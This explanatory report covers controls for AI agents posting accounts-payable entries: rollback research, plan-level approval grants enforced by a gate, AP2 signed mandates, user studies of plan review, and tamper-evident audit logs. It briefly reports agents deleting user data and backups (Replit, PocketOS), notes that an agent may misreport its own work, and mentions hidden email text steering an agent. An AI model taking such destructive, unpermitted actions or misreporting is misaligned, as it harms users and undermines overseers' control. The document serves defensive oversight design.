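In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. They found far more work on storing and retrieving information than on governing it or recovering from mistakes, and they call rollback the rarest capability.

The existing systems differ mainly in how much they leave to the language model. SagaLLM has the model plan the task, find a compensating action for each step and write the code that runs them. Kang and colleagues describe STRATUS as keeping a stack of the actions taken. It uses a severity score to decide whether to keep an attempted repair, and if the repair is rejected, an "undo agent" reverses the actions on the stack.

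*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) moves as much of recovery as possible out of the model and into software that logs every tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it compensates for all the completed calls, latest first. Developers can declare the compensating action for each call in advance, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Otherwise, a language model has to find it.

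They compared RAC with SagaLLM and with an ordinary agent, both with and without instructions to recover from failures. The hardest tests contained failures that the task description didn't mention. Each system had three attempts at each test, all with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Failure | Ordinary agent | Agent told to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
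| Machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, so the first two must be cancelled | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight test is the closest to a reversal in accounts payable, and even the best system left unwanted bookings in one attempt out of three. When Perera and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all four systems failed every time, although the ordinary agent now coped with permanent breakdowns in all three attempts.

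Three attempts are too few for a firm ranking. Most of RAC's developers work for WSO2, a software company, and they had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it, so the results may understate what the original SagaLLM could do. With the usual limits removed, SagaLLM went through ten rounds of replanning on the permanent-breakdown test and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. In a ledger, each would be a visible entry that somebody had to explain. Automatic reversal therefore needs a limit on the number of writes, just as the agent's ordinary work does.

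RAC has two defaults that a finance department would have to change. If it can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes the tool had no lasting effect. That is reasonable for a tool that prints a message on the screen, but wrong for one that makes a payment. Waghmare and Sufi's software instead treats an unknown tool as irreversible. RAC also undoes everything when recovery fails, which makes sense when booking a trip if there is no flight home. But if an agent posted 400 invoices in one run and the last one failed, RAC would reverse 399 correct entries.

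Narrower repairs need a check on what the model proposes. Chang and Geng gave four models ten disruptions each in a simulated factory schedule, after some of the work was done. A gate that checked the responses admitted 24 of the 40 and rejected 16, four of them explicitly on safety grounds. In one of these, a DeepSeek model proposed changing two steps when the limit was one. In a separate case, Claude, rather than the gate, rejected a request to roll back the whole schedule because that would have contradicted completed work. The models could also answer that no repair should go ahead, so the 16 rejections do not cleanly measure how often they proposed bad repairs.

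Nothing invalid got through the gate, but the gate's own rules define what counts as invalid. In a related test on six factory schedules, repairing only the affected part changed about 7 operations on average, compared with 60 for a full recalculation, which produced shorter schedules. The smaller repair is clearly preferable for a ledger, because other people rely on every entry.

These experiments mostly cover the easier case, in which a tool reports an error and the software undoes recent steps that are still in its log. When a reviewer finds a wrong invoice three weeks later, no tool has reported an error, and the supplier may already have the money.

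### Keeping the old values out of the agent's reach

Restoring an old value requires a copy of it, and a backup gives little protection if the agent's credential can delete both the data and the backup. After the Replit agent deleted a user's data in July 2025, the user got it back. In April 2026, a deletion at the software company PocketOS removed both the database and its backups.

The accounts-payable agent should therefore have no permission to change or delete before-images, backups or logs. The gate should withhold a write when it can't save a before-image, as Waghmare and Sufi's software did every time they made the saved copy unavailable in their file tests.

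They also warn that an undo command is no reason to let an agent act alone, because the command may depend on conditions that nobody has checked. To check them, a company can restore last night's backup to a separate machine, using only credentials that the agent doesn't hold, and then reverse a test invoice after a colleague has edited it.

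## Plan-level approval with limits enforced during execution

Some writes can't be undone, so a person should decide on them beforehand. But few people can carefully review hundreds of separate requests a day. Plan-level approval replaces those requests with one decision about the whole set of writes.

### From a plan to a grant

Suppose the accounts-payable agent is preparing the day's payment run. It first writes a plan that lists the records it will touch (120 invoices that are due), the changes it will make (pay each in full to the account on file) and the conditions that will make it stop, such as a disputed invoice. The supervisor can edit, approve or reject the plan. Software can put unusual entries, such as a supplier's first payment, at the top of the list. At ten seconds a line, the supervisor can read all 120 in 20 minutes.

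*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that works this way for tasks on the web and in files. If the request is unclear, the agent asks a question before it plans. The user can edit the plan's steps directly or by message, and the agent starts only after the user accepts the plan. Mozannar and colleagues hypothesize that reviewing the plan first helps because a misunderstanding is easier to fix before a task than after hours of work, and because the user may know something that the agent doesn't. In their example, the agent plans to look on Amazon for a laptop charger that is officially sold only on Microsoft's own site.

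Their prototype writes plans in ordinary sentences because people can read and edit them more easily than program code. However, a gate can't reliably compare a write with a sentence such as "pay the invoices that are due", so software has to turn the approved plan into a grant, the set of limits that the gate enforces. If a language model writes the grant, it may leave out a limit. Wang and colleagues cite a system whose model-written rules covered only 71 percent of the required constraints. The supervisor should therefore approve both the agent's description of the grant and the grant itself, which ordinary software should display in readable form.

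### The check on each write

Let L be the list of permitted combinations of record, field and operation, C the cap on the total value, n the maximum number of writes and T the time at which the grant expires. The gate keeps a running total S of the value committed so far and a count k of the writes. A proposed operation o on field f of record r, with amount a at time t, passes only if

(r, f, o) ∈ L,  S + |a| ≤ C,  k + 1 ≤ n  and  t < T.

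After the write commits, the gate adds |a| to S and 1 to k.

L has to contain combinations of record, field and operation. If it listed them separately, a grant to read bank details and change payment dates would also allow the agent to change bank details. The formula uses the absolute amount |a| because otherwise a credit note of minus 10,000 dollars would allow another 10,000 dollars of payments.

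The gate also has to check a write and reserve its amount in a single step. With $1,000 left under the cap, two $800 payments could both pass if the gate checked both before recording either. If a write fails, the gate releases the reservation.

A cumulative cap matters because limits on the number and size of invoices can still allow a total far above normal. A grant for up to 400 invoices of at most 5,000 dollars each permits two million dollars of invoices in a day, more than three times the normal 590,000 dollars. The daily cap of 650,000 dollars from the audit example would remove most of the excess.

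### A payment run of 120 invoices

At 09:30 the supervisor approves a plan to pay 120 invoices worth 177,000 dollars. The grant lists the 120 payments, caps the total at 177,000 dollars and the number of writes at 120, and expires at 15:30. Three of the invoices, worth 12,000 dollars in total, come from a supplier that has asked to be paid into a new bank account. One of the supervisor's colleagues phones the supplier and approves the change at noon. The agent starts to assemble the payment run at 14:00, and the payment system is due to release it to the bank at 15:00.

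The four conditions stop some mistakes but miss two serious ones:

| Proposed write | Result under the four conditions | Extra condition needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a listed invoice in full at 14:02 | Passes, correctly | None |
| Pay an invoice that arrived at 13:00 | Fails, because it is not on the list | None |
| Pay a listed invoice at 15:35 | Fails, because the grant has expired | None |
| Pay the same listed invoice twice | Passes until the cap or the count runs out | Each entry can be used only once |
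| Pay the supplier whose bank details changed at noon | Passes | The bank details must be the version the supervisor saw |

The payment to the changed account passes because the invoice, amount and time all match what the supervisor approved. The payment system takes the account number from the supplier file, so the payment itself looks the same as before. If the noon change had been fraudulent, the 12,000 dollars she approved at 09:30 would have gone to the fraudster. The grant therefore has to store the version number of each supplier's bank details at the time of approval, and the gate has to compare it with the current version number.

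With that condition in place, the gate stops the run at the first of the three invoices. Nobody has been paid yet, because the payment system hasn't released the run. The supervisor sees the old and new account numbers and her colleague's note of the phone call. She can approve the three payments again with the new number or drop them. If she drops them, the gate should also lower the cap to 165,000 dollars and the count to 117 so that the agent doesn't keep an unused allowance. The gate then repeats the version check for every supplier just before the release, since somebody could change another account between 14:00 and 15:00.

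If the supervisor is in a meeting until 16:00, the stop delays payment to every other supplier. The company can avoid this by specifying in the plan that a changed account removes only that supplier's invoices. Stopping everything is safer when later writes depend on earlier ones, or when the deviation suggests that the agent has misunderstood the task.

A closing report then compares the approved plan with the results: 117 invoices paid, $165,000 in total, three held because of a changed account, and no payments outside the list. Software should build the report from the gate's log and the payment system's records, because an agent that makes a mistake may also summarize its work incorrectly. The report must include approved payments that were never made, since the gate only checks attempted writes and can't detect an invoice the agent skipped.

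### How much the approval leaves open

The 120 payments are the strictest form of plan-level approval, because the supervisor sees every write in advance. Other forms leave more to the agent:

| Form | What the person approves | What the agent still decides |
|---|---|---|
| List of exact writes | Each record and its new value | At most the order and timing |
| Pre-authorised template | A type of write, with a fixed procedure | When a case fits the template |
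| Standing rules | Broad permissions and prohibitions, often with no end date | Which tasks to do and how |
| Goal with a budget | A result and a maximum cost | Almost everything else |

Software engineers already use lists of exact writes. Terraform, a program that sets up servers and networks from written descriptions, can save a plan of everything it would create, change or delete. An engineer reviews the saved plan before telling Terraform to apply it. If Terraform's own record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was saved, Terraform rejects the plan as stale. It may still miss a change someone made directly with the cloud provider. For the same reason, the payment gate should check the supplier file itself, not the agent's copy.

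IT service management has long used pre-authorised templates called "standard changes". A manager approves a low-risk, well-understood type of change and its procedure once, and staff can then carry it out without asking each time. For accounts payable, a template might allow one rent invoice a month from a named landlord, for between 9,900 and 10,100 dollars. It needs an owner and a review date because the lease can end while the template still allows rent invoices. Mozannar and colleagues let users save a plan and run it again, which is convenient but raises the same problem, since a plan that suited last month's data may not suit this month's.

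Standing rules cover even more cases and tend to grow. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Of these rules, 5 percent allow any command and another 43 percent are almost as broad, such as those allowing any Python program. Wang and colleagues call this growth "scope creep". Each "always allow" widens the agent's permissions, and they found only two systems with any way to narrow them again. An expiry date on every rule is a simple remedy, because someone then has to renew the permission deliberately.

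Approving only a goal and a budget gives the agent the most discretion. A manager might tell the agent to collect as many early-payment discounts as it can this week, using no more than 50,000 dollars. The cap limits the possible loss but does not ensure that the agent spends the money well. The company would have to accept that all 50,000 dollars could go to the wrong invoices, and should still restrict which suppliers the agent can pay.

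### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies plan-level approval to shopping. Google launched it in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, among them Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* builds on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the firms that handle the payment. Either can be open, which means it sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, which means it authorises one specific purchase. (Early coverage calls some of these documents intent mandates and cart mandates.)

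A user who is present signs the closed mandates herself, which amounts to blocking pre-approval. If she wants the agent to buy concert tickets while she is away, the process has five steps:

1. The agent drafts open mandates with her limits. A screen that no language model controls shows them to her, and she confirms and signs.
2. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. The specification recommends the shortest expiry time that still allows the agent to finish.
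3. The agent finds tickets, the merchant signs the exact order and the agent signs closed mandates for it.
4. The merchant and the payment firms each receive the open and closed mandates that concern them and check that the purchase meets the limits. They must do this in ordinary program code.
5. They return signed receipts that record success or an error. If the merchant can't settle whether the order meets a limit, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact purchase.

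An open mandate is therefore a grant, and the firms that check it act as gates. The limits in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* correspond closely to those in the formal check above: allowed payees and goods for L, a budget for C, a maximum number of uses for n, and an expiry time for T. To check the budget, the software adds the new amount to everything already spent under the mandate.

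A finance department couldn't copy the design unchanged. AP2's first version is for card payments. It identifies a payee by an ID, a name and sometimes a website, but not a bank account number, so the supplier whose account changed at noon would still match. The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the range for a single payment in cents, but one example gives the maximum as 100.50, while another uses 20000 for 200 dollars. A program that read the second figure as dollars would allow payments 100 times too large. The company should test every limit by attempting a write just above it before relying on the gate.

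Budgets also need one shared record of spending. If two payment firms each kept their own total, an agent could spend the full budget through each of them. The specification forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected, but it also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the firms have to enforce the limit themselves. A valid signature proves which limits the user approved, but the user may not have understood them.

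### Whether people judge plans better than single requests

People seem to engage more with plans than with single requests. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users are unlikely to reject that many plans by reflex, so the 39 percent figure is decent evidence that they read them.

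The rate at which users reject plans doesn't show what share of the bad plans they catch. If 20 of 100 plans are bad and users reject 39, they may have rejected all 20 bad plans and 19 good ones, or 39 good plans and none of the bad ones. Users may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their minds. To calculate the share of bad plans caught, someone has to know which plans were bad.

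*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes a study in which 248 online participants were given six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. An agent planned and carried out each task in a simulation. Three of its plans were sound and three were flawed. About half of the participants could view the plans but not edit them before saying whether they trusted each one to produce a correct result.

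These participants were about as likely to distrust a sound plan as a flawed one. Averaged over tasks and groups, about 13 percent distrusted the plan in each case. Depending on the task and group, the share ranged from 3 to 21 percent for flawed plans and from 3 to 19 percent for sound ones. One flawed plan still led to the right result in about three-quarters of attempts, so trusting it was often reasonable. But another never worked without editing, and only 11 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other distrusted it.

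The plan that never worked put two currency exchanges into a single step. The software turned each step into one action, so the agent skipped one of the exchanges. A reader could easily miss this because the plan mentioned both. A supervisor could likewise miss that a well-written payment plan doesn't match what the software will do, which is another reason to show her the grant.

The other 121 participants could edit the plans, and 104 of them did so at least once. Editing raised the success rate on the double exchange from 0 to between 10 and 13 percent, but on average it made the plans slightly worse. The quality of the sound plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. The company should therefore run the same automatic checks on a supervisor's edits as on the agent's plan.

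He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, and today's much more capable agents probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But the participants' trouble in telling plausible plans apart has more to do with people than with the model, and better-written plans could make it worse. A supervisor who knows her suppliers has better information than the participants did and more to lose, since their only financial stake was a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result.

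### An experiment with standing rules

Yan's August 2026 experiment also tested whether people are better protected by rules they set themselves. It had 113 participants in three groups. The 34 people in the first group approved or refused each of 18 actions, seven of which were out of scope. For the second group, a model reviewed the same actions first and passed the doubtful ones to the participant. The third group set four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

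| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Mean time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules did worst, mainly because their rules decided so few actions without asking them. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 245 out-of-scope actions in this group, the rules blocked 31 and let 15 through. Participants were prompted to decide on the other 199 and approved 133 of them, or 67 percent. The group that decided on every action approved 40 percent. Yan can't explain the difference, partly because the rules determined which actions each person saw.

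The automated-review figure also depends on human decisions, because the model referred all seven out-of-scope actions to the participants, who approved 46 percent of them. A gate that refused those actions without asking the participants would have blocked all seven.

Only the gap between users' own rules and approval of every action remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Recruitment was random at first, but Yan later added participants only to the group that wrote rules. The result was similar without these additional participants.

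These results are evidence against broad standing rules, which are only one form of plan-level approval. The participants wrote their rules without seeing a plan, and the rules had no amounts, recipients or expiry dates, so the results are of little use for predicting how well a supervisor would judge a list of 120 payments. They do show that "ask" is a weak limit. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked every out-of-scope action and no required ones. In other categories, the participants' "never" rules blocked 11 required actions. A company can avoid both problems by writing narrower rules for its agent, such as by blocking payments to any account less than 30 days old unless someone has verified the account by phone.

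### Steps whose inputs nobody knows yet

The most serious objection to plan-level approval is that a person can't judge a step before its inputs exist. Wang and colleagues argue that users can't specify every permission in advance, because new subgoals appear during a task, outside conditions change and the agent has to replan. When the supervisor approves a plan at 09:00 to post the day's invoices, she is approving a procedure and a set of limits, because most of those invoices haven't arrived yet.

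In *Plan-Then-Execute*, an agent made a sound plan for the task of planning a trip to Japan. During execution, however, it usually chose an itinerary from its search results that didn't match the request. Without further checks, it got the right result in 3 to 6 percent of attempts. A reviewer couldn't have found this mistake in the plan, because the plan didn't include the itineraries.

The usual response is to split the task when the missing information becomes available. The agent can collect the invoices, match them with purchase orders and prepare the entries under a grant that allows only reading and drafting. It then submits a list of the exact writes for approval. This works well for payment runs because every invoice is known before any money moves.

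Such checkpoints help only if people use them well. In the Japan task, participants who could check and correct each step raised the success rate, but only to 22 or 23 percent. Another drawback of approving later is that the agent has already read the suppliers' emails, and text hidden in one of them may have influenced the list. An email that arrives at 10:00 can't widen a grant that the supervisor approved at 09:00. The company can have both protections by keeping the morning's limits in force and checking the afternoon's list against them.

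Checkpoints can also bring back the approval fatigue that plan-level approval is meant to prevent. If 5 percent of the 400 daily invoices fall outside the grant, the supervisor gets 20 questions, or 40 minutes of work at two minutes each. If 25 percent do, she gets 100 questions, or more than three hours of work, and may well start approving by habit. Wang and colleagues suggest finding ambiguities before execution and asking about them while the user is still thinking about the task. That would work for questions the supervisor can answer once for the whole day, such as how to treat a missing purchase order.

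Five successive 10 percent extensions to a grant look small but raise its cap by 61 percent. Each extension request should show the original, current and proposed limits, as well as the write that caused the request. The gate counts both the total value and the number of writes so that the agent cannot avoid a stop by splitting a large payment into several small ones.

Narrow grants are the other reply to the objection. The supervisor still can't foresee every input, but a narrow grant limits the damage if she is wrong. Such grants work for postings and payments whose permitted suppliers, amounts and dates the company can state in advance. They work badly when the agent has to exercise judgement, for example in settling a dispute with a supplier over damaged goods. A cap of 5,000 dollars would prevent a ruinous settlement, but it would allow an offer of 3,000 dollars whether that offer was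 fair or needless, so the supervisor should approve the actual offer. For routine invoices, the company can accept that some errors will fall within the grant and audit a sample of the completed run.

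## The records each pattern leaves

A wrong invoice that passes under a grant may sit in the ledger for weeks before a supplier or an auditor questions it. By then the supervisor has approved many other plans and probably doesn't remember this one. An investigator has to work from the records, which should answer five questions about any entry:

1. Who authorised it?
2. What did that person see?
3. What changed?
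4. Was the change within the authority that the person and the agent had at the time?
5. Did anyone later undo it?

Ordinary software logs rarely contain the answers to all five questions, because developers write them to find faults and each program records whatever its developer thought useful. Tallam argues that a company instead needs one audit record for every decision, with the same fields each time and protection that reveals any alteration.

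### Record types and fields

| Pattern | Record | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking pre-approval | Request | Exact write, agent's account, person who gave the task, version of the affected record |
| | Evidence shown | Copy of what the screen displayed, time of display |
| | Decision | Approve, edit or reject; any edit; time; version of the approval rule |
| | Approver | Identity, method of log-in, authority at that moment |
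| | Commit receipt | Request ID, hash of the write, ledger's document number, time |
| Post-action audit | Before-image and after-image | Old and new values, agent's account, person who gave the task, time |
| | Selection | Version of the rule, random starting point, whether the rule picked this write |
| | Verdict | Reviewer, document she compared, "right", "wrong" or "cannot tell", time |
| | Reversal | Document numbers of the original and the reversal, reason, approver |
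| Plan-level approval | Plan | Text of each version, approver, time |
| | Grant | Limits, expiry, plan version |
| | Write log | Each write, the grant it cites, running total and count, result of the check |
| | Exceptions | Write that the gate stopped, limit it broke, person's answer |
| | Closing reconciliation | Planned, completed and missing writes; totals; person who accepted the report |

The copy of the evidence should include the version of the software that displayed it, as Bindschaedler and colleagues' approval ledger does, so that an auditor can reproduce the screen. The copy can't show what the supervisor learned elsewhere, so her note of any phone call to a supplier should be kept with it, giving the number she called and the time.

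Under post-action audit, invoices that nobody reviewed need a selection record too. Without one, an investigator can't tell whether the software didn't select an invoice, the reviewer skipped it or somebody lost the verdict. If the record includes the selection rule and its random starting point, an auditor can rerun the selection and check the result.

If the entries are numbered, the company can work out the most that any missing ones could add up to. Suppose it has lost the records of 50 of the day's 400 invoices. The gap in the numbering shows how many are missing, and the grant limited each invoice to 5,000 dollars, so the missing ones came to at most 250,000 dollars. If the other 350 add up to 516,000 dollars and the gate capped the total at 650,000, the missing ones came to at most 134,000. Tallam tested this kind of reconstruction on 1,000 artificial workflows, and it never ruled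 out an action that had taken place. The method assumes that the gate enforced its limits.

The three sets of records answer the five questions to different degrees:

| Question | Blocking pre-approval | Post-action audit | Plan-level approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | The approver of this write | Nobody individually; a manager let this write class commit without approval | The approver of the plan |
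| What did they see? | The stored copy of the screen | Nothing beforehand; a reviewer may have seen the write later | The plan and the grant, which may not list this write |
| What changed? | The approved write and the commit receipt | The before-image and after-image | The write log |
| Was it within authority? | The approver's authority and the rule version | The gate's rules and caps on that day | The gate's check against the grant |
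| Did anyone undo it? | Only a linked reversal shows this | The reversal record | Only a linked reversal shows this |

A company should keep reversal records under all three patterns. It should also record who decided that a class of writes needs no prior approval, because under post-action audit most invoices have no other human authorisation.

### One wrong invoice in three sets of records

Suppose that on 3 March the agent enters invoice 7731, for 400 dollars, as 4,000. On 12 March an accountant compares the ledger with the supplier's monthly statement, reverses the entry and posts the right amount. Before the correction, the company would have these entries:

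| Pattern | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking pre-approval | 10:12:00 | Request: post invoice 7731 for 4,000 dollars |
| | 10:14:10 | Screen shows the proposed entry beside the supplier's invoice |
| | 10:14:16 | Supervisor approves |
| | 10:14:17 | Ledger posts document 90417; hash matches the approval |
| Post-action audit | 10:12:00 | Ledger posts document 90417 for 4,000 dollars; no earlier entry existed |
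| | 17:05:00 | Sampling rule, one dollar in 10,000 starting at 3,217: not selected |
| Plan-level approval | 09:00:00 | Supervisor approves plan version 3; grant allows 400 invoices of up to 5,000 dollars |
| | 10:12:00 | Write 60 of 400 under this grant: invoice 7731, 4,000 dollars, passes; ledger posts document 90417 |
| | 17:00:00 | Closing report: 400 invoices posted, no exceptions |

The correction on 12 March adds the same two ledger documents in each case, both of which cite document 90417.

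Under blocking pre-approval, the records prove that the right amount was on the supervisor's screen and that she approved the wrong one, but not that she read either amount. She decided in six seconds, while volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 16 seconds with the plainest screen, so she probably didn't compare the amounts. But a slower click wouldn't prove attention, because she might have been answering the phone. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their own design has a related limit, since it can establish that a valid approval covered an action but not that the reviewer made the right decision.

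Under post-action audit, the change is well documented, but no person has judged it. The auditor can verify that the invoice was left out of the sample by chance, since it covers dollars 87,001 to 91,000 in the day's running total and the nearest selected dollars are 83,217 and 93,217. Anyone summarising the day for a manager must not report "not selected" as "no error found".

Under plan-level approval, the records show that the supervisor accepted invoices of up to 5,000 dollars, but not that anyone considered this one. The invoice can be traced to that approval only if the write log cites the grant. If two supervisors had plans running that morning and the log cited neither, the company couldn't tell whose approval covered the invoice. The closing report doesn't help either, because it compares the ledger with the plan, and 4,000 dollars is consistent with both.

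### Protecting the log from alteration

These records are poor evidence if the people or programs they describe can edit them. Append-only storage allows entries to be added but not changed or deleted. A reviewer who enters the wrong verdict corrects it with a new entry that refers to the old one.

An administrator may still be able to get around such a restriction. In the 2008 forum post *Changing UNAME in table CDHDR from WF-BATCH to unique username*, a developer describes a change history in SAP that named an automated account instead of the employee who had released a document. The developer wrote a function to overwrite the name. It had no effect inside the automated process but worked when the developer ran it from a personal account. The developer wanted to make the history more accurate, but the same function could presumably have replaced one employee's name with another's.

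A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it. If eᵢ is the content of entry i and H is the function that computes hashes, then

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

If somebody changes entry 60 from 4,000 dollars to 400, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 61. To hide the change, the person would have to recompute every later hash, which takes a computer well under a second for 400 entries. The company should therefore send the latest hash every hour to someone outside its control, such as its auditor. A rewritten chain won't match the auditor's copy. The copy also reveals whether someone has cut entries off the end of the log, which leaves a shorter but still valid chain. Changes to entries added since the last hourly copy can still go undetected.

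Tallam adds a digital signature to each record, so a forger would also need the signing key of the component that made the decision. Neither measure shows that an entry was true when it was recorded. If the gate records the wrong account number, the chain preserves that error.

Deleting old entries also breaks the chain. According to Tallam, a company must either keep the hashes needed to check the remaining entries or accept a date before which nobody can verify the log. It should decide this before it deletes anything.

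If system clocks disagree, a valid approval can appear to come after the write it authorized. For example, an approval application whose clock runs 40 seconds fast may record an approval at 12:00:30 for a write that the ledger dates 12:00:05. All systems should take their time from the same source and record it in Coordinated Universal Time, which has no daylight-saving changes. The commit receipt should also include the hash of the approval record. Nobody could have computed that hash before the approval record existed, so it shows that the approval came first without relying on a clock.

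Finally, the log must be stored where neither the agent nor the accounting system's administrators can alter it. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes software for running agents that keeps detailed evidence of each operation, but acknowledges that an administrator with direct access to the database can alter that evidence. The design assumes that this administrator can be trusted. A company that may have to investigate its own administrators should keep a second copy of the log with a different team or an outside provider.

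Zhang also forbids the software to treat any evidence record as permission to act. Otherwise, anyone who could add a line to the log could approve their own write. Approval records that a gate relies on need much stricter control over who can create them.

### What SAP, Salesforce and ServiceNow keep

Business systems keep their own change histories, which give investigators a second source. Many large companies use SAP software for their accounts, and SAP's help page *Concept* describes "change documents", each with a header for the change and items for the fields. Salesforce's *Field Audit Trail* covers customer records, and ServiceNow's *Exploring Auditing* covers service tickets and similar records.

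| | SAP change documents | Salesforce field history | ServiceNow audit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | Old and new values of fields that developers have flagged, with user, date and time | Changes to up to 20 fields per type of record, or 200 with the paid Field Audit Trail | Old and new values, user, time and any reason given, for tables with auditing switched on |
| How long | As long as the company keeps them in the database or an archive | 18 to 24 months, or until someone deletes them with Field Audit Trail | Indefinitely, by design |
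| Examples of gaps | Unflagged fields | Long text, multiple-choice and formula fields | Bulk imports, XML imports and updates from some web pages |

In SAP, the application program has to pass the old and new values to the logging functions, so a program that changes data without doing this leaves no change document. This matters for agents because they usually work through interfaces built for other software. SAP's *BAPI does not generate change log when rejecting a document* describes a case in which rejecting a purchase request through a programming interface left no entry in the change log. According to SAP's *Archiving Change Documents (BC-SRV-ASF-CHD)*, companies can move old change documents out of the database and keep them for the period required by law or for technical reasons. For long-lived master data, which would include a supplier file, SAP requires companies to archive the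 change documents separately from the data.

When someone deletes a Salesforce record, its tracked history is deleted too, except for anything already copied to the archive, which by default happens after 18 months. If an agent changed a customer's address and then deleted the customer's record a week later, both the record and the evidence of the change could disappear from the live system.

ServiceNow gives the example of a record with 132 updates in its history, only seven of them audited. Some omissions are deliberate, such as automatic updates that would bury the useful entries, but others were caused by a fault. Before the Brazil release, documented in September 2026, ServiceNow created audit entries in the background, and cancelling a transaction could stop an entry from being saved. It now creates the entry in the same transaction as the change, unless an older setting overrides this.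 By default, it doesn't audit deletions from certain tables, including the audit table itself, which is another reason to keep a copy elsewhere.

ServiceNow users may also mistakenly think that history has been lost. According to ServiceNow's *Differences Between Audit and History Sets*, the history screen normally reads from a faster copy that keeps detailed changes for at most 21 days, but the system can rebuild that copy from the full audit table.

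A company can find most of these gaps by creating, changing, rejecting and deleting a test record through the same interface and account the agent uses, then checking what appears in the history.

### Joining the agent's log to the change history

The gate's log shows what the agent asked for and who approved it, while the ledger's history shows what changed. To connect them, the gate gives each write an ID, which the accounting system stores in a reference field. The gate then saves the document number that the system returns, so each record points to the other. If the system has no suitable field, the company has to match entries by supplier, amount and time, which fails when the agent posts two 400-dollar invoices from one supplier within seconds.

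The company should compare the two records every day, in both directions. A write that appears in the gate's log but not in the ledger may have failed, or the ledger's history may not cover that kind of change. A ledger entry under the agent's account that is missing from the gate's log is more serious, because someone or something has used the account without passing through the gate. If the log has 400 invoices and the ledger has 401, somebody needs to look at the extra one the same day.

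Some writes will have an uncertain result because the connection failed before the ledger replied. Zhang's software records each intended action before sending the request. If it crashes before confirming the result, it marks the result as unknown and doesn't repeat the request without checking whether it succeeded. The daily comparison can then resolve most of these cases.

Vendors have started to provide parts of this link. Salesforce (2026) describes one trace of an agent's conversation and another of the programs it ran, joined by a shared ID. Without the details in the second trace, a developer would see that an action had failed but not whether it had touched the database. The company still needs the record's own ID to find the corresponding change in the field history.

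The "last modified by" field on a record holds only the most recent change, so it cannot replace a change history. Oracle's *About the Information in Modified Fields on Records* also warns that its customer-management software sometimes updates such fields without explicit user action.

### How shared accounts break the link

The search for unexplained ledger entries works only if the agent has its own account. If it shares one with a nightly import that posts 600 invoices, the comparison produces 600 unmatched entries every day, and nobody will notice an extra one from the agent. If it uses a clerk's account, everything the clerk enters by hand shows up as unmatched.

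Shared accounts can also hide the approver. SAP describes cases in which a person releases a parked invoice through its standard workflow, but the ledger shows the workflow's system account as the user who posted it. SAP's *'WF-BATCH' is displayed in WF log instead of User ID for approval* describes how the workflow log also shows the system account when someone changes the payment block while releasing a parked document, so an investigator looking for the approver would find the system account in both records.

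SAP's *Changes made with workflow user WF-BATCH do not appear in log report* describes updates to employee records that were missing from the report even though the company had set the fields to be logged.

ServiceNow customers have reported similar confusion with agents. In *How to find AI agent updated history*, a user called divyanshupa described building an agent that updates employees' medical policies and finding that the history showed an untraceable ID, which changed with each run. Another customer complained in *Now Assist AI Agent updates to Incident shows AI did it* that the log listed "AI" instead of the employee who had asked for the change. Someone explained in a reply that the agent writes under its own system identity, so the label was correct, but it didn't let anyone trace the change to the employee. These are individual complaints and don't show how common the problem is.

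Using the employee's identity has the opposite drawback. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents run entirely under the user's identity. An agent therefore can't do anything the user couldn't do, and one person is answerable for every job. But the scheduler records the agent's jobs as the user's, so an investigator needs other logs to tell them apart.

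The best arrangement records the agent and the person separately. In GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, an event can include a marker that an agent acted, the agent's session ID and the user who started the session. Datadog's *Track agentic usage in your organization* also separates the agent from the person who delegated the task, but only for agents and actions the company has already added to this scheme. If a ledger has room for only one name, it should be the agent's. The gate's log can hold the clerk's and approver's names, and the write's ID links them to the ledger entry.

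### Whether to keep the agent's stated reasons

An agent can also record why it made a write. Suppose its note on invoice 7731 reads "total of 4000 taken from line 7", and line 7 of the supplier's document reads "400.0". A developer can see at once that the agent dropped the decimal point and search for other invoices with the same format. Without the note, finding the cause might take hours.

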